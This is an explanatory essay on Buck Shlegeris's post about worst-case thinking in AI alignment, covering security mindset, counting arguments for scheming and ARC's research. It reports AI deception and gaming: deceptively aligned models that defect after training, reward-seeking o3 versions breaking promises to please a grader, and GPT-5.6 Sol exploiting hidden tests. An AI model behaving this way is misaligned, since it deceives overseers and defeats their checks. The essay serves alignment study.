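# Buck Shlegeris on worst-case thinking in AI alignment

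## What the post argues and the debate it joined

Worst-case thinking means reasoning or planning as if some part of a situation will go as badly as it could. People usually contrast it with the average case, which is how well something does across the situations that actually occur, weighted by probability. Worst-case thinking is common in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because many people in the field fear that a capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm.

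On 23 December 2021, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris published *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers discuss their work. He argues that researchers have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst, and that they often confuse these reasons and make mistakes as a result. He neither recommends assuming the worst in general nor warns against it.

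Shlegeris made one of the mistakes himself. Shortly before publishing, he noticed that he had confused two arguments about training. One concerns a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend), which has a motive to exploit any gap in the checks it faces. The other concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its error. SGD may well produce a misaligned AI, but it has no motive to, so the important question is how often it does.

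### Redwood Research in late 2021

Shlegeris was then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a ten-person alignment lab in Berkeley, California. In an online question session that October, Redwood described its work as applied alignment research, which meant taking ideas for aligning AI and finding out how to make them work in practice. One question was about P(doom), the field's term for a person's probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Redwood gave a rough estimate of 25% for this century, falling to perhaps 15% if the amount of alignment research doubled. The person who wrote the reply added that they had made up the second figure on the spot.

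Redwood's main project that autumn aimed at worst-case performance. The lab took a language model that continues stories and tried to stop it from ever adding an injury, without making the writing noticeably worse. A classifier estimated whether a person would see an injury in each proposed continuation, and the system generated new ones until one passed. In an account of the project for Redwood Research, Shlegeris likened it to earlier work on training models to summarize from human feedback, "but for worst-case performance rather than average case".

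The fiction shows how much the two standards can differ. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to lead to an injury, so even the unfiltered model would have looked nearly harmless on average. But the classifier passed as safe an excerpt in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the continuation reads "It had the effect that you'd expect." *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes tools that Shlegeris and colleagues then built to help people find such failures. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team acknowledged that it had missed its original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell.

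### Security mindset

Much of the argument for assuming the worst came to alignment from computer security. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, did much to spread the phrase "security mindset". In a 2008 column, *The Security Mindset*, he recalled a children's ant farm that came without ants. The buyer wrote an address on an enclosed card, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote down. In his account, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how someone could make them fail.

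Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of AI, regards this as the easier half of the skill. In MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, he calls imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". For example, a programmer who worries that an intruder will read the file of users' passwords encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk, then perhaps encrypts that key and hides a second one. Even seven keys would add little, because an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

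Yudkowsky's preferred answer is to store no passwords. The computer instead keeps a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two values. The argument that the system is safe then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. According to LessWrong's reference page on the term, a designer who only looks for holes could go on finding and patching them forever. Yudkowsky wants a positive argument that the system is secure, based on few assumptions.

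Yudkowsky also wants those assumptions to be plain statements of fact that a person can stop and doubt. His example assumes that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, so a guesser faces at least 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. That limit rests on smaller claims: one guess per second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections, and less than a month of trying. Together they allow roughly 800 billion guesses, or less than one chance in a thousand of hitting a given password. The standard is demanding, but it involves estimating what attackers can really do rather than simply assuming they can do anything.

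Rare failures matter because a deliberate search can find ones that random testing would miss. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to optimization more than to the presence of an enemy. Optimization pressure is a search through many options for those that score highest on some measure, whether or not anyone means harm. An adversary is a special case, an agent that searches for the options that are worst for you.

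Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, says the analogy with computer security is limited because an AI will not be an adversary if its developers succeed. They still need similar scrutiny to get there. One of Yudkowsky's own examples in the MIRI dialogue also hardly depends on an adversary. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, he replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, since developers could build the system to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it. Shlegeris counts this kind of argument, for designs that work whatever the facts turn out to be, as a separate reason for pessimistic assumptions.

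### Six reasons and two questions

The reasons in Shlegeris's list, in order, are these:

1. An adversary is searching for the options that are worst for you, so a very rare option may be the one you get.
2. Nobody is searching for bad options, but most of the available ones are bad, as when most of the policies that SGD could find (a policy is the rule by which a trained model turns inputs into actions) are misaligned.
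3. A solution built for a pessimistic threat model, a statement of what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, will also work in easier conditions.
4. Effort makes the most difference where success and failure are about equally likely, and for a person with a low P(doom) those are worlds worse than the one they expect.
5. Many individually unlikely failures can together make a serious risk, which justifies "Murphyjitsu", the practice of listing the ways a plan could fail and removing them one by one.
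6. People are generally too optimistic about their plans, a tendency that psychologists call the planning fallacy.

The sixth came from Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, and Shlegeris gives it a single sentence. Near the end, he also passes on a simpler division from Mary Phuong, who had commented on a draft. She separates the question of when you should believe things will go badly, because they in fact will, from the question of when you should focus your efforts on the worlds where they do.

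The arguments about an adversary and a mostly bad space fall under the first question, and the one about marginal impact falls under the second. The rest fit less well. Generality fits the second only loosely, since a researcher who adopts a pessimistic threat model hopes to solve the easy cases along with the hard ones. Murphyjitsu involves both a forecast that the small risks add up and a decision to spend time on each. The planning fallacy concerns forecasts, but its place on the list is doubtful because it justifies only a somewhat gloomier estimate than one's first, not assuming the worst case.

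Phuong's division also explains the practical advice in the post, where Shlegeris drafts replies to a critic who calls the feared outcome far-fetched. Someone who thinks most of the options are bad should deny that the outcome is far-fetched and argue about how common the bad options are. Someone facing an adversary can grant that the harmful action would be strange and still expect it, because a powerful process is selecting for it. When the reason is generality, marginal impact or Murphyjitsu, Shlegeris would concede that the outcome is unlikely and defend the work anyway. A researcher who mixes up these reasons may therefore concede a point worth contesting, or defend a working assumption as if it were a forecast.

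### Schneier's case against worst-case thinking

Schneier (2010), who had done much to popularize the phrase "security mindset", had already sharply attacked the second of those errors in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*. He objected to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, mainly in counterterrorism and airport security. He argued that such thinking considers only half of the costs and benefits, and that it makes anyone proposing an action prove the worst outcome impossible. He added that it can support either side of a question, since a nuclear power plant might melt down and a country without one might run out of power. It also rewards ignorance, in his view, because people who know less have more room to imagine. He called this "possibilistic" thinking, as opposed to thinking in probabilities.

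The two essays are compatible. In 2008 Schneier described a student who got her car back from a dealership by giving only her last name. He praised her for noticing that a thief could do the same. Whether the dealership should tighten its procedure was a separate question that depended on things like liability and insurance.

A commenter who admitted to not having read the whole post yet drew a similar distinction, arguing that security work requires realistic probabilities, not worst-case assumptions. Those probabilities must be corrected for the chance that an intelligent agent will make unlikely events likely, which means listing cases exhaustively, including the weird ones, and then allowing for any that were missed. This seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's password arithmetic. It also shows when the disagreement stops mattering in practice. The realistic estimate and the worst case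 differ when the attacker is weaker, but they coincide when the attacker can find any flaw, because the corrected probability that a flaw will be exploited then approaches one.

Of the items on Shlegeris's list, Schneier's objection applies most directly to the adversary. Shlegeris says that people facing one must look for systems "which we can strongly argue are infallible", which is close to the demand for proof that Schneier rejects. Pointing out that the adversary is real does not answer the objection, because terrorists are real adversaries too, and Schneier still thought the response to them was out of proportion. The demand is reasonable only if the adversary is good enough at searching to find whatever gap remains, and somebody has to argue for that in each case.

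Murphyjitsu is open to the same criticism. People can always imagine another failure, and adding a precaution for each one leads to something like airport security. Shlegeris claims only that stamping out such failures is probably worth some people's time, which already takes costs into account. The complaint about treating the possible as certain doesn't apply to generality, because the researcher never says that the bad case will happen. The complaint about costs still applies, since a pessimistic assumption can make a problem impossible to solve.

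Schneier's criticism applies less to the other three reasons. The claim that most of the options are bad may be false, but it is a claim about probability and so isn't possibilistic. Judging marginal impact means comparing costs and benefits, which requires an estimate of how likely failure is. The planning fallacy is based on a record of past plans. Schneier's description fits best when people shift from one reason to another, such as when a researcher adopts a pessimistic assumption for convenience and later treats it as a prediction. In that respect, his essay supports Shlegeris's complaint about confusion.

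### Two verdicts

LessWrong users review and vote on each year's posts after a delay. In *The 2021 Review Phase*, the organizers encouraged reviewers to discuss how readers might use a post and how different posts fit together. Shlegeris's post received two reviews that differ on its worth.

One reviewer called the post "relatively banal meta-commentary" and saw it as a list with no clear connecting theme. In this reviewer's view, it touched on an important idea of Yudkowsky's about marginal impact without developing it, then trailed off into items such as the planning fallacy. The reviewer also found no deep differences in the section on how the reasons differ, only things to say when someone challenges your plausibility. The other reviewer had not realized how muddled they were about the topic until they read the post, which gave them a good framework for thinking about it.

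The first reviewer is right about the structure, since Phuong's two questions could have organized the whole list but appear as an afterthought. The complaint about verbal replies is less fair. In the reply about adversaries, Shlegeris says he would change his mind if given an argument that no adversarial selection is taking place, or that bad actions either don't exist or are too hard for an adversary to find. Those are claims about the world, and they don't affect whether, say, a pessimistic threat model is a useful research tool.

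This suggests testing whether the reasons on the list really differ by asking, for each one, what fact would make a sensible person give it up and whether that fact would also rule out any of the others. If it would, Shlegeris may have counted one reason twice. Proof that nobody is reading your messages, for example, would show that there is no adversary, but a cryptographer would still have reason to design as though there were one, so these two reasons are distinct.

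## A hostile optimizer and a space of mostly bad options

To illustrate the danger of an adversary, Shlegeris describes a misaligned AI that proposes actions to a team of ten smart people, who check them for hidden traps. Few of the possible actions would be devastating, but the AI will probably find a harmful one that the team misses. SGD isn't trying to cause harm, so the risk from it depends on how common misaligned policies are.

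Suppose training picks one of 1,000 policies, all equally likely, and ten of them are misaligned. The risk of picking a misaligned policy is 1%. If developers rule out nine of the ten, one misaligned policy remains among 991, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose training did pick a misaligned policy, and the checks on its actions have ten gaps. Closing nine of them may achieve almost nothing, because the AI is searching for a gap and needs only one.

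Given these numbers, a critic can reasonably call the danger far-fetched during training but not once the AI is running, so Shlegeris recommends a different reply in each case.

Shlegeris mostly shares Yudkowsky's attitude to adversaries, but he worries less about an AI that becomes superintelligent during training and uses unknown physics to escape from an isolated computer. He thinks such an AI would probably wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, which they will want to do to make money from it.

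### Search without malice

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) uses draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to show how a search makes rare outcomes likely. He gives the chance that a single draw exceeds 4 as about 0.006%, but that is the chance of landing more than 4 from the mean in either direction. The chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.003%. Yet the largest of 100,000 draws exceeds 4 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always does.

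A search over many options can also turn a small error in its target into a large error in the result. If a search draws random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499, then with ten draws the pick is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With a million draws, it is almost certainly near 1, which is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. Changing the target to 0.501 would make the pick almost certainly near 0. Garrabrant stresses that this happens with any optimization, not only the adversarial kind. He does not demand certainty that an AI is safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

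A commenter on Shlegeris's post made the same point about software. Users rarely want to break a program, but their efforts to get something done tend to push it into cases its developers did not plan for. The commenter added that a user who is unusual in one way is more likely to be unusual in another, so odd combinations come up more often than one would naively expect.

The important question, then, is how strongly a process favors bad options over good ones, whatever its motive. In the example above, training was equally likely to pick each policy. The table shows what happens if it is instead 100 or a million times as likely to pick any given bad policy as any given good one.

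| Preference for each bad policy over each good one | Risk with ten bad policies | Risk after removing nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Shlegeris's description of SGD matches the top row, and his description of an adversary matches the bottom one. The middle row is a process with no hostile intent that still makes a rare problem as likely as not. Removing most of the bad policies helps a good deal there, but far less than someone would expect from counting them alone. His claim about SGD holds if "how common" means how often training produces bad policies, but fails if it means their share of all possible policies.

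Another commenter described a selection process that repeats until it produces something bad. If AI progress slowed but developers kept training models at about the same level, each run might have only a tiny chance of producing a model that manipulates its own training and can take over, but eventually one would. At a 1% risk per run, 100 independent runs give a 63% chance of at least one such model. Cutting the risk to 0.1% lowers this to below 10%, but after 1,000 runs it is back to 63%. Making bad models rarer still delays the first one, whereas rarity would not delay a capable adversary. The commenter also noted that a rare outcome can account for most of the expected harm if it is bad enough.

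### Counting the ways to go wrong

How often training produces a misaligned policy is a factual question, and people have tried to answer it by counting. Shlegeris cites *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal, which it will pursue later.

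Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the incentive with an agent whose goal is to reach corner B of a grid, while its developers are training it to reach corner A. The agent will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it heads straight for B, they change its goal and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

The argument about paths starts with a model like this one, which has a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, knows something about what training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. It has a strong incentive to learn exactly what training rewards. Once it knows, it can score well whatever its own goal is, so training puts much less pressure on that goal, which may then stay fixed. The fixed goal is probably wrong, because most goals that fit the training data agree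 with the intended goal only on that data.

Only the claim about most goals involves counting. The rest describes a mechanism, and someone could reject it by denying, for instance, that models will have goals that last beyond a single task. As a counterpoint, Hubinger and colleagues mention that looking for chances to defect takes computation that a model with the intended goal could spend on the task.

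In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argued against a simpler version of this argument, from AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on "scheming", a common name for this kind of deception. In that version, many goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

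Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A network trained on 992 of those pairs could give any answers to the rest, and almost every possible set of answers is wrong. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize to sums they have not seen. Bad solutions also exist, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These were often close to the good networks that SGD finds, but SGD avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that you cannot infer what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes, and they put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

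Hubinger replied that they should have counted parameter settings rather than functions, because training chooses a network's settings and many different settings can compute the same function. A commenter gave the simplified example of a network that can hold a one-megabyte program. If storing the training answers in a table takes half a megabyte, the other half can contain anything, which allows about 2^4,000,000 such programs. A short program for the general rule leaves almost the whole megabyte free, so it has vastly more versions. By this count, most programs that fit the data generalize, and the addition example no longer refutes counting.

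The drawback of this defense is that it relies mostly on simplicity. A later commenter asked what counting still contributes if some possibilities are far more probable than others. Another replied that "helpfulness" is one entry in a very long list of possible goals, and that a sufficiently capable model with almost any of the others could score well by scheming. The same person conceded that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thought the effect might be negligible.

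Carlsmith's own reply was more modest. In his example, a man eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese food is a sensible first guess, and learning that the man played golf last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses should not change that guess much. Likewise, the fact that SGD avoids memorizing its data is only weak evidence about schemers unless the same bias works against both. Carlsmith added that if researchers know which models SGD favors, they should use that knowledge, and the number of models of each kind hardly matters.

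The result of a count also depends on how you describe the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes this point with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any sensible description. The reply was that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution readily produces legs.

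It seems fair to treat the count as a weak starting estimate that knowledge about training should quickly override. It cannot support near-certainty of disaster, but refuting it only removes a reason for a high probability, which doesn't justify one as low as 0.1%. Belrose and Pope do have separate reasons for a low probability, but they only sketch them. One is that networks tend toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue.

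In an encouraging experiment that came up in the discussion, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the result is evidence about ordinary mistakes in learning, not about a model that knows what its developers want to see.

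### Pessimism as a forecast

An argument that most outcomes are bad is a prediction, as some pessimists insist. In January 2023, participants in a discussion under a post by Nate Soares of MIRI considered whether an AI built from many crude heuristics that mostly point toward some aim would still pursue that aim after reflecting on itself and resolving its inconsistencies. One participant was unsure. Another thought failure quite likely, at least after naive training, and wrote, "I don't see this as worst-case thinking." They said they were speaking from a model that many readers did not share, and thought a claim like this could perhaps warrant 90% confidence but not 99.9%.

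Shlegeris recommends this kind of answer to people who think the space of options is mostly bad. Giving it also commits them to showing why their picture of the space is right. The participant acknowledged having made no particular attempt to do so, so the other side could doubt the forecast but had little to examine.

Besides doubting the forecast, Pope argues with Belrose that even a powerful search inside an AI need not make it act like an enemy. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They do not expect the system to blackmail the management into canceling surgery, however many plans it generates. They think it would more likely find a plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

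That is a good reason not to assume that every strong search produces a schemer, but it doesn't justify relaxing, because the patient still goes without an operation. The search has found an extreme option its designers did not want, much as Garrabrant would predict, and someone looking for ways the system could fail might have caught it.

A commenter in another discussion made the related argument that although developers put enormous effort into reducing GPT-3's errors in predicting text, the model does not behave as though low error were its goal. If asked to choose its own training data, it would not simply pick the text that was easiest to predict. This objection is harder to answer with theory because it concerns what a particular kind of training does to a model. But GPT-3 learned by imitating text, and developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores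 the model's behavior and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

### What training selects for

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit that nobody intended to reward, even if the grader doesn't detect it. Suppose that a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these attempts score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. If each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its average score, about 12% of attempts include the habit after one round and 81% after twenty.

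Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it correlates with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models to track traits that training selects even though the reward does not target them. Shlegeris co-authored Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a similar framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common.

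A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to seek reward. Sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominate even when it starts out rarer. As in the middle row of the table, the outcome depends on both the initial share of a bad policy and how widely its strategy earns reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend. So the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's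 leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

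Højmark and colleagues had checked the method on short Python tasks, using models they deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But reinforcement learning may not always have the effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible, since the models and their training differ.

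Even in o3, a preference for the grader is not hostility toward people. The experiment does not distinguish a model that pursues a high score as an end in itself from one that pursues it to protect some other goal until it can act on that goal. Only the second is deceptive alignment. The result therefore gives some support to the claim that training can favor unintended policies, and much less to Hubinger and colleagues' specific forecast.

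It does matter for how developers should treat the models they get. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. Whatever the model's ultimate aim, it was searching for weaknesses in the check, so if developers fixed one, it could look for another. SGD can therefore produce an adversarial model even though SGD itself is not an adversary. In much of his later research, Shlegeris assumes that a model may be hostile and studies how people could still use it safely.

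## Pessimistic assumptions as a research method

Shlegeris also defends pessimistic assumptions that nobody expects to come true. His example is public-key cryptography, whose inventors asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. His imagined cryptographer concedes that usually nobody is listening, but keeps the assumption because it is simple and because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. If the cryptographer can't find such a method, they at least learn that people must keep eavesdroppers out some other way.

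A toy version shows that the problem can be solved. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same calculation with it and sends Alice 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises 8 to the power of 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which they can use as a key. The eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret. Anyone could find the secrets here by trying every power, but with numbers more than 600 digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do so in a reasonable time.

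An eavesdropper who could also alter messages could defeat this solution by posing as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. A solution to a pessimistic problem also works in situations that are easier in the same respect, but it may fail in one that is worse in another respect.

One of Shlegeris's two examples from alignment is that researchers often look for "competitive" methods, which would produce an AI about as cheap and capable as one built without them. Such a method would help even if companies and governments never agreed to hold back unsafe systems. He says much of the motivation for seeking one is this generality, not a belief that there will be no useful global coordination.

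His smaller example concerns adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make a model behave badly and train it on them. Sometimes they may know that a model would misbehave in a situation they cannot create. For example, a model might turn harmful if it saw a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030, and nobody can compute such a record in advance. "Relaxed" adversarial training would let developers supply some kind of description of the input instead. Researchers working on it assume that they have no interpretability tools for reading a model's internals, because they want an alternative to those tools. Later developments have supported the assumption fairly well. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more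 immediate practical problems.

Shlegeris is willing to work on cases he admits are far-fetched, as long as nobody has yet convinced him that the assumption makes the problem impossible. An impossible problem has no solution that could be applied to easier cases.

### Is the worst case easier to study?

One commenter on the post thought the worst case was also much easier to think about. In this view, the simplest assumption is the best case, in which the problem never comes up, and the second simplest is the worst case. Theorists often prove results about the worst case long before they prove them about the average case.

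Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, disagreed, saying that in machine learning they usually make a problem impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit what a learner can infer about cases it has not seen. Suppose a program must label ten objects "yes" or "no" and has seen the right labels for eight. There are four possible ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely to be right, every method gets one of the two labels right on average, and in the worst case it gets both wrong.

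Learning works in practice because real problems have patterns. In a later discussion, the LessWrong user .CLI similarly argued that the theorems probably do not rule out an alignment technique that always works, because they cover all possible problems and alignment is only a subset of those.

Steinhardt did not object to assuming the worst about one part of a problem. But a researcher then has to choose which part, so the assumption is no longer especially simple. Steinhardt also found this approach generally much harder than working with the data at hand. He had once designed a method that made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. The statistical assumptions turned out to be unreasonable, and the method was too brittle to use.

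Another commenter replied that it depends on the goal. A learner cannot guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but it can guarantee low regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option in some fixed set. For example, a program can make yes-or-no predictions by randomly following one of ten forecasters, giving more weight to those with better records. Over 10,000 predictions, a standard algorithm of this kind makes on average at most about 107 more mistakes than the best forecaster, even if an enemy chooses the outcomes. If all ten forecasters are bad, the program will be too. The commenter hoped that building a robot that does not deliberately murder you would be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, but did not know whether it was feasible.

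The researcher known as davidad drew the opposite lesson from the theorems, that the worst case is too easy. He argued that if no method can beat a brute-force search in the worst case, brute force is already optimal. Steinhardt answered that people need an acceptable solution, and that the best worst-case solution is usually unacceptably bad. Davidad agreed, and wrote that finding the best option is usually easier for the worst case than for the average case, but finding an acceptable one is harder, and in machine learning typically impossible.

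For example, let *f*(θ, *x*) be the score of design θ on input *x*, where higher is better. Design A scores 10, 9 and 1 on three equally likely inputs, and design B scores 4 on all of them.

| Standard | Value of design θ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | max over *x* of *f*(θ, *x*) | 10 | 4 |
| Average case | E[*f*(θ, *x*)], the probability-weighted mean | 6.7 | 4 |
| Quantile case | largest *t* such that P(*f*(θ, *x*) ≥ *t*) ≥ 1 − *q*; here *q* = ½ | 9 | 4 |
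| Worst case | min over *x* of *f*(θ, *x*) | 1 | 4 |

Under each standard, a designer picks the θ with the highest value, so the worst case favors B and the average case favors A. If the lowest acceptable score is 5, B fails even though it is the worst-case optimum. Regret favors A, which scores at most 3 points below B on any input, while B scores as much as 6 below A. The quantile case is the score a design reaches on at least a share 1 − *q* of inputs, so it equals the worst case when *q* is 0 and becomes more lenient as *q* rises. Engineers who run online services use it when they track, for example, the response time that 99% of requests meet, and davidad thought machine learning researchers underused it.

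Steinhardt also pointed out that a design's worst score can't exceed its average score, so any design that is acceptable in the worst case is acceptable on average. This states Shlegeris's argument for generality mathematically, but it helps only if such a design exists. Steinhardt expected most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem "entirely impossible". He was more optimistic that many assumptions based on experiments would remain true up to AI with human-level general abilities.

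### Looking for stories of failure

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a way of working from pessimistic assumptions in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted a competitive training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. He alternated between proposing a method and looking for a way it could fail. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice, and he could use simple, extreme cases because the method was supposed to work even in those.

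Christiano starts with an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. This fails if some plan lets the AI tamper with the cameras undetectably, since a faked video can look better than any real outcome. He next proposes training AI assistants to point out what the human judges missed. But the AI may have learned about events off camera through a search too large to split into pieces that assistants could check.

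He then considers searching only for models of the world that people can understand with help. In his failure story, the AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom, and nothing pushes it to learn how the atoms relate to things people care about. This story was inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. The difficulty returned in a version where the AI's model is less detailed but still alien.

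When a commenter asked Christiano how he decided that a story was compelling enough to send him back to looking for methods, he answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows it isn't. If every method looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he checks the stories for contradictions and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. Another commenter thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions, and asked whether Christiano would accept one that made a failure very unlikely without excluding it. This matters because a researcher who may dismiss only impossible failures can easily end up with a problem that can't be solved.

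Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He was optimistic partly because people in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He would also count a general account of why alignment fails in the worst case as a success. He did not expect a proof of safety. He wanted experiments to proceed alongside the theory because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

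### ARC's attempt to predict rare failures

ARC's program has since become much more mathematical, but *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, still lists its target as the worst case. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, begin with a simple form of adversarial training. Developers build a detector *C* that gives 1 to a catastrophic output and 0 to any other. One process looks for a distribution of inputs *D* that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while another adjusts the model *M* to make them as rare as possible:

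min over *M* of max over *D* of E[*C*(*M*(*x*))], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Random tests can easily miss very rare failures, as in Yudkowsky's example of the program with one-kilobyte inputs. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore set out to predict the behavior of neural networks better than random sampling can. One of its researchers gives an updated account in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a network's inner workings, without having seen one, and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

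ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen. Its researcher illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), scoring each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose that in a random sample of 1,000 numbers, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling would put the average over all the numbers at 0.04. ARC's alternative still expects the two scores to be equally common among the unsampled numbers, so its estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Someone who relied on sampling would misjudge a model that behaves well only in tests, because its other behavior does not resemble the sample.

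ARC has an estimator that beats sampling on average across simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure. ARC hopes to identify that structure and treat each network as a typical member of a narrower family, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. As of mid-2026, ARC did not fully understand any nontrivial example, and an ARC researcher wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

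ARC's research program is pessimistic about only some things. Most cryptographers believe a computer program can be scrambled so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Analyzing a finished network could then be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the network during training. ARC is also willing to use samples to learn what users ask for, since training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. Both choices fit Steinhardt's advice to be careful about where to assume the worst.

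The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges that the approach works in the worst case only if every possible behavior has an explanation, which is a demanding assumption. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further objection that ARC's methods would have to explain scheming reliably even where it does not affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that does not affect performance. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

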